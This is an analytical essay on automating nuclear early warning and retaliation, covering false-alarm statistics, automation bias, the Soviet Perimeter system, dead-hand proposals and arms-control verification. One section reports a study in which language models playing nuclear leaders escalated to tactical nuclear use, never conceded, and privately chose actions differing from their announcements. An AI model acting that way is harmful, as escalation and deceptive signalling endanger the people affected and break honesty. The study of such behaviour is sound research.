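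The alarms described above happened on five separate days, including two in June 1980, and none led to war. So few cases are weak evidence of how reliably people handle such alarms. If people mishandled one in five, a rate chosen only for illustration, five in a row would still end well about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The sample is also biased, because if one of these alarms had started a nuclear war, few people would have survived to study it.

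However, the argument for limits requires only that people catch some errors that an automatic system would have acted on, not that they be reliable. They did so in 1979 and 1980, when NORAD's processed data falsely showed an attack and a machine set to launch on that data would have launched.

### What one alarm is worth

Officers who doubt an alarm on a quiet day have the odds on their side. The following figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and on one day in 10,000 it reports an attack that isn't happening. The chance that an alarm is real is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

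0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

Attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by about a hundred to one, even though the system catches 99% of attacks. This surprises most people, who expect its alarms to be right 99% of the time. The table shows the number of alarms over ten billion days, which is long enough to avoid fractions, and adds a second sensor with the same error rates.

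| What gives the alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9,900 | 1,000,000 | About 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 9,801 | 100 | About 99% |
| Two sensors, where 1 in 100 of the first's false alarms also fools the second | 9,801 | About 10,100 | About 49% |
| Two sensors that always share a false alarm | 9,801 | 1,000,000 | About 1% |

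If a second, fully independent sensor also reports an attack, an alarm that was probably false becomes almost certainly real, but the second report adds almost nothing if the two sensors share every fault. Real sensors usually fall between these extremes because they have something in common, such as a power supply or a piece of code. If a common fault causes just one in a hundred false alarms, the probability that the attack is real falls from 99% to about 50%.

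The assumed false-alarm rate is lower than the record suggests. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months come to about one every 137 days, though the comparison is rough because the Pentagon's duty officer called the one on 3 June 1980 partly to end the incident. The chance of an attack also changes with events. If leaders in a severe crisis thought it was one in a thousand per day, the same alarm from a single sensor would imply a 91% chance of attack. A false alarm from a faulty chip would therefore be most convincing during a crisis, when a mistake would also be most likely to lead to a launch.

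Sensors can't measure that underlying chance, so it has to come from somewhere else, such as an officer's knowledge of the political situation or a number that an engineer has put into the software. A learned model can accidentally acquire a very bad estimate of it from its training data. Suppose that half the training examples were simulated attacks, and that the model's scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 99% then means that the evidence is 99 times as likely if there is an attack as if there isn't. On an ordinary day with a one-in-a-million risk of attack, the same evidence raises the chance to only about one in 10,000. An officer who read "attack, 99% likely" on the screen would be misled even though the model was working as trained.

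### How merging can undo the second sensor

Software that merges satellite and radar data can preserve the value of having both. With the figures above, if the satellites report an attack and a working radar that should see it detects nothing, the chance of an attack is about one in 10,000. A program that calculated this correctly would reject the alarm sooner than any officer could.

A program that combines sensor reports wrongly is dangerous because a fault in shared software can look like agreement between the sensors. One sensor can also influence another before their reports are combined. If a satellite report directs the radar to search one patch of sky and accept fainter echoes there, a satellite error makes a radar error more likely. In a learned model, the fault may be hard to find. If the satellites and radars agree in nearly all of its training examples, the model may in effect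 ignore one of them and will still do well on tests that resemble its training.

Something similar happened in 1979 without any machine learning. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the apparent attack did not look like a local glitch, because it showed up on screens at SAC and the Pentagon as well as at NORAD. But all three were displaying the output of one computer system, so their agreement was no stronger evidence of an attack than a single report.

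The direct lines from the sensors exposed the error, but Hart and Goldwater explain that only the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all the main command posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. If the test scenario had shown only missiles coming over the Arctic, the other posts could have checked it against satellite data but would have had no direct radar data.

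After June 1980 the military made more use of the separate lines. SAC's duty officer used to have to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack, but now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also issued procedures for confirming a warning before anyone moved forces in response, according to a command history published by the National Security Archive.

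### Why people stop checking

A separate display is useful only if someone looks at it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that many people don't.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task that required watching gauges and responding to events. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it caught 97% of the same events. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were fully reliable.

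Airline pilots also failed a test of this kind, so the problem is not limited to students, who might be unusually trusting. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 pilots in a simulator and showed them a false engine-fire warning with no other sign of a fire. Every pilot who responded to it shut down the engine. Most of them later remembered other evidence of fire that had not been there. This is worrying for nuclear warning, where the safeguard depends on officers reporting accurately whether a second source confirms the first.

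The type of help an automated aid gives also matters. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports an experiment in which 18 people matched friendly units to enemy targets in a simulated military command post. Correct advice sped up their decisions. When the aid was right most of the time, its occasional errors impaired decisions more for people who received a recommendation than for people who received only organised information. This is a reason to treat software that selects a response more strictly than software that analyses data, although a laboratory study of 18 people is weak evidence on which to base a treaty.

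*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger study of a security task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Training might therefore help, but a short course could leave officers with the level of knowledge at which over-reliance is most likely.

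None of these people were missile-warning officers, who rehearse for false alarms and know what is at stake. The officers of June 1980 showed hardly any automation bias, probably in part because frequent false alarms had given them practice at doubting their machines. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained that such events were "not a rare occurrence" and said he found the complacency about them disturbing. Such complacency could lead to the opposite error, in which people are so used to false alarms that they dismiss a real attack.

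Suppose better software cut false alarms from one day in 10,000 to one day in a million. A single-sensor alarm would then mean about a 50% chance of attack, so officers would be right to take it much more seriously. But the alarm would still be about as likely to be false as real, and the officers receiving it would never have dismissed one or known the system to be wrong.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

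Officers may soon have advice from language models as well as alarms from sensors. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested how such models behave as leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as the heads of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models only in words. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and told only the side that had the accident.

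The study's most quoted figure, 95%, has two meanings. In the main results of his paper, Payne gives it as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts, posturing or demonstrations. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives it as the share of games with tactical (battlefield) nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* supports the second meaning with a count, reporting that at least one model used a tactical weapon in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. Neither meaning implies that a given model used nuclear weapons in 95% of its games, and Payne's figures for each model are lower.

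| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases, and only Gemini's was a deliberate choice. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned them into full strategic war. Those choices were already extreme, but GPT-5.2 did not choose full strategic war, as the table seems to record. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, so some of the tactical uses may also have been accidental.

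No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats did not work well either. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, a category that includes signals and threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports 25% as the rate after nuclear use, but the rate was 18% when a side had gone as far as tactical nuclear use or beyond.

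The most relevant result for human deliberation is the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline (apparently one game in six) and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Even so, a model that looks cautious in tests without time pressure may recommend something very different when told that time is running out, as it always would be in a nuclear warning conference.

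These games can't show how likely an AI adviser is to start a war. The models played leaders with assigned personalities in a contest for territory, and games usually ended with one side's defeat. No model had to judge whether a warning was real, and no human adviser or officer could object. No humans played for comparison, so the tournament can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Twenty-one games is a small sample, especially once divided by model and deadline, and developers replace such models within months.

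Some earlier work did compare models with humans. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models it tested are now several generations old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from August 2026, widens the range of tests to include proliferation and arms control. Payne's games show, more narrowly, that the same model can be restrained or ruthless depending on how someone describes the situation, which is a flaw in software that drafts a leader's options.

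### Whether better machines could give people more time

People also make mistakes under stress, and a limit on automation that ignored this could make warning less safe. Human and technical errors together put the test scenario on NORAD's screens in 1979. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" in June 1980 even after the officers had decided that the data were wrong. They wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals.

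Machines could have helped with some of these alarms. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon woke Odom to tell him that a radar had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The object was part of a rocket falling out of orbit. Software that matched new radar tracks against a catalogue of orbiting objects might have identified it before the Pentagon called Odom.

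The repairs after 1980 also relied heavily on automation. NORAD added error-checking codes to its messages and a program that compared what it sent with what it had received. It also installed an alarm that sounded whenever its computer sent the other posts a missile warning. These changes spared officers work that machines do better, without replacing their judgement. Horowitz and colleagues argue more generally that automation, used well, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. They compare it with autopilots and the automatic controls of nuclear power plants, which have improved safety.

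The comparison with autopilots is only partly fair. Autopilots improved over millions of flights as investigators learned from crashes, but nuclear warning systems have no similar supply of real cases. People also rarely try to fool an autopilot. Horowitz and his co-authors warned in 2019 that an attacker could feed a neural network data designed to make it misidentify something with high confidence, and that this problem had no known solution. In 1980, the faulty chip produced random numbers that made no sense as an attack, which helped the officers. If someone had deliberately faked a plausible attack, they would have had to rely much more on the separate feeds.

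Automation also does not necessarily shorten the time for a decision. If software confirms or rejects a satellite report two minutes sooner, the president has two more minutes to decide, if nothing else changes. That gain disappears if commanders plan to launch two minutes earlier, or if a rival's faster forces cut the warning time by as much. The claim that automation leaves people less time is therefore a prediction about how governments will use the speed, and it is the least certain step in the argument for limits.

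The steps about false alarms and independent information have firmer support, and they justify a narrower limit than a general suspicion of machines would. Officers should be able to see each type of sensor's detections before software combines them, and people should decide whether an attack is real. This limit would have allowed every technical repair NORAD made after 1980. It would also allow a learned model's assessment to appear on a separate screen, as long as the satellite and radar reports stayed next to it.

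## The case for automating retaliation

A rule that people must decide whether an attack is real assumes that those people will still be alive. An enemy could strike the capital and the main command posts first, which strategists call decapitation. The victim's missiles and submarines might survive but go unused because nobody with the authority to launch them was left. An attacker who expected this would see much less risk of retaliation than the size of the victim's arsenal suggests.

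Automatic retaliation would remove an attacker's incentive to kill the leadership, because the surviving missiles would launch whether or not anyone was left to order it. An attacker might also count on a surviving officer hesitating. Retaliation can't save anyone once the warheads have landed, so the officer might see no point in killing millions more people, whereas a machine would fire anyway. On this view, the officer's freedom to refuse is a defect, even though it protects against false alarms.

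A government whose leaders fear a decapitation strike more than a malfunction could therefore refuse a limit on automation, or secretly break one, without being reckless.

### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union built the only known system of this kind, Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, a post on his website about Russian nuclear forces, Podvig (2026) distinguishes Perimeter from the general method Soviet planners developed for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. The nickname covers both, but Perimeter is one communications link within that method, made up of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads.

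Podvig writes that from the early 1970s the Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, though this doesn't rule out an option to launch on warning. The table shows how retaliation would work without the leadership.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The leadership sends a "preliminary command", which allows a launch order to follow | Testimony and Podvig's reconstruction; accounts differ on whether this happens in a crisis or only after a warning of attack |
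| Sensors | Instruments look for nuclear explosions on the country's soil by measuring tremors, radiation and air pressure | Testimony |
| Loss of contact | Reserve command posts check whether they can still reach the leadership | Testimony |
| Launch order | Officers in a bunker send the order, or equipment sends it without them | Disputed |
| Command rockets | Rockets fly over the country and transmit the order to the nuclear forces | A test in 1984 and a commander's public statement |
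| Launch | Surviving missiles in silos fire without any action by their crews | Podvig's account, which the 1984 test partly supports |

The command rockets are the best-documented part of Perimeter. According to *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*, an explainer from the Russian news outlet RBC, a secret 1974 decree ordered their development because an enemy might jam ordinary communications. In the 1984 test, a command rocket took off near Polotsk, in Belarus, and triggered the launch of a heavy missile at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan. The missile's warhead hit a test range in Kamchatka. Perimeter entered service in January 1985. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed that it was still on duty. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* quotes him describing it as a way to get an order to launchers that other channels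 could not reach.

The best-known account of the middle steps comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives a version of it. In his account, once switched on, the system looked for a nuclear explosion and then checked for a working link to the leadership. If it found no link, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Yarynich also thought that Perimeter made war by mistake less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, confident that his country would retaliate even if the warning was true and the attack killed him.

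The main dispute is over whether a person has to send the launch order. Former Soviet officials contradicted one another on this in interviews in the early 1990s. General Varfolomei Korobushin described a system that would launch every missile automatically once its sensors detected an attack. General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had considered an automatic trigger but thought it too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said that the head of the General Staff had rejected the design on Korobushin's own advice.

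A 1985 Communist Party document is better evidence, since its author was not writing for outsiders. The author complained that a proposal for an automatic mode was getting too little attention, so the system evidently did not work that way then. Even the proposal would have switched it to automatic only in a crisis. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) cites Podvig's book as saying that designers considered letting the command rockets launch unless someone sent an order to stop them within a set time, much like the box with the timer. They gave up the idea because they might not be able to stop the process.

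The dispute revived in September 2026, when The Sunday Times, the Danish organisation Danwatch and the Russian Dossier Center published an investigation of Object 1335, a command post inside a mountain in the Urals. Procurement records point to a building project with about 20,000 tonnes of steel and at least 24 underground chambers. The evidence about automation is much thinner. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who took part in the upgrade, wrote that the system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) takes a developer's claim of this kind to mean that Russia no longer needs the final human decision once it has activated the system in the right mode.

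Podvig replies that the ability already existed in the 1980s. This is hard to reconcile with his 2006 post, which said that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", unless the post concerned only the rockets and his reply concerned the command posts. The public evidence suggests that Perimeter relied on a human crew in the Soviet period. An automatic mode may exist today, but a retired general's praise for a system he helped to upgrade is weak evidence that it does, and no evidence that Russia would use it.

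Podvig doubts that the last person in the chain matters much. If an officer deep in a mountain has orders to turn a key when a red light comes on, a wire from the light to the key would do the same job. He worries more about automation in assessing warning data and issuing the preliminary command. But he also recounts a case from Yarynich's book in which people further down the chain did matter. The missile forces' command centre once sent a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others recognised the error.

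### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States may need an automated system too, mainly because a president would have so little time to act. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. They feared that hypersonic missiles and hard-to-detect cruise missiles would leave the president six minutes at most. Under their proposal, the president would approve responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, choose the appropriate response and direct the forces.

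Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives to automating retaliation. The United States could build forces better able to absorb an attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles near its rivals' borders, to put them under the same time pressure and push them towards arms control. They saw drawbacks in all three, and admitted that AI was "no panacea" either.

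They described the system in more detail about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with his advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the system in manual mode would show him the response he had chosen for the most similar attack and leave the decision to him. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary that he had done so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and any disagreement would bring in a human.

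*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* states that "no serious proposal has emerged" to entrust a computer with the decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode looks like one, unless the president's choice in peacetime counts as the decision. They think it does, and say that their design gives AI no decision-making authority. But a president who chose in advance from a list of imagined attacks never judged whether a detected attack was real, or whether the closest scenario matched it well enough.

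The comparison with Perimeter is also misleading because the two systems have very different triggers. In most accounts, Perimeter sends no launch order until nuclear weapons have exploded on home soil and contact with the leadership has failed, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The American system could act on a warning alone. Requiring several algorithms to agree might not prevent a mistaken launch, since they could all have learned from the same simulations or be receiving the same false data.

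### The cost of a false trigger

Suppose that an automatic system lowers the yearly chance of a decapitating attack from *a* to *b*, but adds a yearly chance *f* of launching by mistake. If all nuclear wars are equally bad, the system makes the world safer only if:

f < a − b

For example, if the chance of attack each year is 1 in 1,000 and the system halves it, the gain is 1 in 2,000, so the system must launch by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. These numbers are invented, and no government could measure the real ones. But a system that waits for explosions on home soil is much more likely to stay within such a limit than one that acts on warning data, which produced several false alarms in the United States in 1979 and 1980 alone.

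Switching the system on only during crises would reduce the time in which it could fail, but a crisis is also when an enemy is most likely to be jamming sensors, attacking satellites and feeding in false data. In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to Lowther and McGiffin's first article, O'Brien (2019) pointed out that they had cited a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. A Go program always has the exact position of every piece, whereas a warning system under attack might be unable to distinguish true readings from false ones. If engineers made the system cautious enough to ignore doubtful data, he argued, it would lose the speed that was the reason for building it.

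### Survivable forces and human successors

O'Brien also disputed that the new Russian weapons have changed much. The Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary missile over a long flight, so leaders have more time to act, though they know less about where it will land. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not command posts far inland. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach Washington with little warning, but they could do that during the Cold War too.

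His alternative was to ensure that forces and people survive. The United States always has missile submarines at sea, and a president could give each submarine's commander a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions to open if the government has been destroyed. Mobile command posts and a restored ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight would also help. None of these measures requires a machine to judge whether an attack is under way.

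Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to other people in various circumstances. This has its own risks, since a commander might mistake a broken radio for a destroyed government or start a war on his own initiative. But a commander in a well-hidden submarine has no six-minute deadline and can wait for hours or days while he looks for other signs that his country has been destroyed.

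This alternative depends on submarines staying hidden. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that he was "profoundly worried" about this because AI is good at picking faint signals out of noise. He said the United States can't count on hiding its submarines even over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi did not think the danger was close.

Automatic launch orders solve the problem of forces that survive an attack but receive no orders. Even if McGuire is right, such orders would not make submarines harder to find. If the forces can't survive an attack, automation can help only by launching them sooner, in response to a warning that may be false.

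### Automation as a means of coercion

A state could also automate its nuclear weapons to get its way in a dispute. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give three reasons a government might do this. It might fear decapitation, it might fear that an enemy using AI would defeat its conventional forces before it could respond, or it might be losing a conventional war and turn to nuclear threats.

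Such threats are usually hard to believe, because using nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state invites devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because his opponent can see that he is no longer able to swerve. Handing the launch decision to a machine might have the same effect. Another War on the Rocks article describes Schelling's "little black box", a device that responds automatically to the enemy's actions and so gives the enemy less reason to test the other side's resolve. The tactic fails if both sides use it, because two drivers without steering wheels will crash.

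Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. All participants first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read one of two versions in which he explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. People controlled the launch in the non-automated version, while in the automated version AI would launch the weapon as soon as Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order.

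In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public read the explicit threat, about half of them in each version. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others did, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of the others. But the automated version said outright that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out this statement. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

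In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) took part in the third experiment, which used the milder wording. Each MP read both explicit threats in random order.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, not automated | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat (7-point scale; higher means less willing to defy it) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
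| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by accident | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more credible or more likely to cause an accident than the non-automated one. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying it, a difference of ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a machine was involved, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. The 2026 article says that automation made the threats more credible, which was true for the public but not for the MPs.

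Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of people thought nuclear use more likely than not after an ambiguous threat, and 56% after an explicit one. Support for defying Russia fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they increased public support for defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

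These experiments show how people react to a written story with nothing at stake. In a real crisis, MPs would hear from allies, officials and voters, and the prime minister would have more say than any other MP. Readers of the automated version also learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, which would be the hardest question to settle in practice. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about this could weaken the threat. A survey of the threatened side also cannot show whether a Russian leader would accept the danger of losing control. The results are therefore modest evidence that automation could help a state to coerce others, though a leader in a desperate position might still act on them.

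### Announcing automation or hiding it

An automatic threat works only if the other side knows about it. Lowther and McGiffin would therefore have the president tell the adversary that he had switched to automatic mode. Podvig presumes that the Soviet leadership would have done the same under the 1985 proposal. Yet Moscow kept Perimeter itself secret. According to RBC, American intelligence found out about it from the 1984 test launches, and the press first reported on it in 1993. The secrecy suggests that Soviet leaders valued Perimeter mainly as a way to get orders through, which it could do whether or not the enemy knew about it.

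Russian officials have since cited the Dead Hand in public threats. In August 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded adversaries of it, and President Trump responded that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

A state that automates to save time does not need to tell anyone, because software that assesses an attack two minutes faster saves those two minutes even if no rival knows about it. Disclosing the software could help an enemy deceive or disable it, and might reveal that officers no longer check its output.

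This makes a limit hard to negotiate. A government that uses automation as a threat would have to give up the threat or openly reject the limit, while one that uses it for speed could sign and secretly keep the software. Its rivals would suspect this and, without a good way to detect cheating, would have a reason to keep their own. The limit would then work better against systems that governments publicize than against hidden software that acts on warnings, even though the hidden software may be more likely to start a war by mistake.

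Another problem is that a government could bluff by claiming to have an automatic system while keeping people in charge. It would gain some of the coercive effect without the risk of a malfunction. Even an honest government would probably not reveal which sensors trigger its automatic response, because an enemy could then attack or fool them. But an enemy who doesn't know the trigger might set it off by accident, for instance by bombing a radar in a conventional war.

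### Which states would lose from a limit

The United States would lose little from a ban on automatic launch. McGuire argues that removing the human would add substantial risk for minimal benefit, because American crews train to carry out the president's orders and the country has planned extensively for decapitation. The United States would lose more from a limit on software that analyses warnings, as long as it keeps silo-based missiles and the option to launch them on warning. Britain relies on submarines for its entire arsenal, and France for most of its own. Both countries are close enough to Russia to have very little warning of an attack, but a hidden submarine doesn't need to launch quickly.

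Russia has more reason to automate. McGuire thinks it did so because it doesn't trust its own people to fire. This would explain why missiles in silos can launch without their crews, but not why Perimeter had a crew in the bunker. Other experts point to American weapons. *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Есина, 2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, quotes the American arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis as saying that Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches at Norway's military academy, links the work in the Urals to the bunker-busting bombs that the United States used in Iran.

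But if Russia's bunkers can protect a crew, it doesn't need a machine to replace the crew. Russia also has airborne command posts. It could therefore accept a rule that a person must send the launch order, which would only slightly weaken its ability to retaliate. A ban on the command rockets would weaken that ability much more, because the rockets would carry a launch order whether it came from the president or a machine.

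The interests of the other nuclear-armed states are less clear, and most of what follows is inferred from their geography and forces. China seems to be moving towards launch on warning, so it would probably object more to limits on automated analysis of warnings than to a ban on automatic launch. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles between them would arrive within minutes. Pakistan also has weaker conventional forces than India, one of the conditions under which Schwartz and Horowitz expect a state to consider automation.

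North Korea has a small arsenal and much stronger enemies who could try to kill its leaders at the start of a war. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, but doesn't specify whether officers or machines would carry it out. By publishing the law, North Korea gets some of the deterrent effect of an automatic system whether or not it has built one. It would have little reason to give up that deterrent effect unless its enemies also limited the missiles and aircraft that threaten its leadership.

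## Treaties on missiles, warheads and radars as models

Like North Korea, the United States and the Soviet Union feared giving up an advantage that the other side might secretly keep. They limited their missiles, warheads and missile defences anyway, because each could check most of what the other was doing. Their treaties set numerical ceilings, banned whole categories of weapon, and restricted the design and location of radars. Anyone drafting a limit on automation could try each of these methods.

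### Ceilings on launchers and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first limits on missile launchers in 1972. An interim agreement barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles. The United States then had 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement also capped submarine launch tubes but did not limit warheads. Negotiators counted launchers because a silo takes many months to build and satellites can photograph it, while a spare missile can be stored unseen in a warehouse.

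Each side checked the other by national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, so neither had to open its bases to visitors. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, which the two leaders signed on the same day, made this possible. It barred each side from interfering with the other's sensors or using "deliberate concealment measures" to defeat them.

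Counting launchers left a large gap, because during the 1970s both sides fitted missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. A silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or ten. Under SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, if a country had ever tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would observe it.

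SALT II also allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile, so the negotiators had to define "new". According to a White House fact sheet of January 1984, published by the Reagan Library (1984), a missile was new if it differed from an existing one by more than 5 percent in length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight it can send towards its targets), or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. Even with this precise rule, the two sides disagreed about the Soviet SS-25. The Soviet Union said the missile was not a new type, while the White House called it a probable violation in 1984 and a definite one in a 1985 report, published by the Reagan Library (1985).

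Photographs can show a missile's length but not its weight. Analysts estimated weight from telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its own engineers during a test flight. Acceleration is roughly thrust divided by mass, so an analyst who knows the engine's thrust can use the missile's acceleration to estimate its weight at each moment. A country can prevent this by encrypting the signals. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and the White House accused the Soviet Union of breaking that rule. The rule was hard to enforce because a country that can't read a signal can't easily prove that the signal was needed for verification.

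START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, mostly closed this loophole. With few exceptions, both countries had to broadcast telemetry from their test flights unencrypted, and afterwards they handed over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The treaty limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. It also required data exchange, in which each side declared the number, types and locations of its weapons, and the other side could check the declaration by on-site inspection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that these inspections mostly involved simple measurement.

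New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the ceilings and replaced the fixed numbers for missiles with an actual count.

| What New START limited | Ceiling for each side | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | One each |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | The actual number on each missile, but one for each bomber |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | One each |

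The rule for bombers was deliberately inaccurate. A B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, but its weapons are normally in storage. Negotiators could also agree on a simple rule more easily than a realistic one.

Twice a year, each side gave the other a full account of its forces, listing every missile and bomber by a unique identifying number. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only undeployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile carried, picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the design. If a state had secretly added a warhead to one in ten of its missiles, one random check would have a 10% chance of exposing this, and ten checks would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰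 ≈ 0.65).

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

### What a ceiling on automation would count

An equivalent treaty on automation would set a maximum level for each of the four functions, from acquiring information to carrying out a decision. It might, for example, cap analysis at level 5 and selection at level 2, where the computer offers a full set of options.

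Inspectors will agree on the number of silos in a field, but they might disagree on the level of automation in a warning centre. Suppose that software merges the sensor data into one verdict, and officers can open a second screen to see the satellite and radar reports separately. One inspector might rate the analysis at 5 because the separate reports are available, while another who sees the same equipment might rate it at 8 because the officers hardly ever open the second screen.

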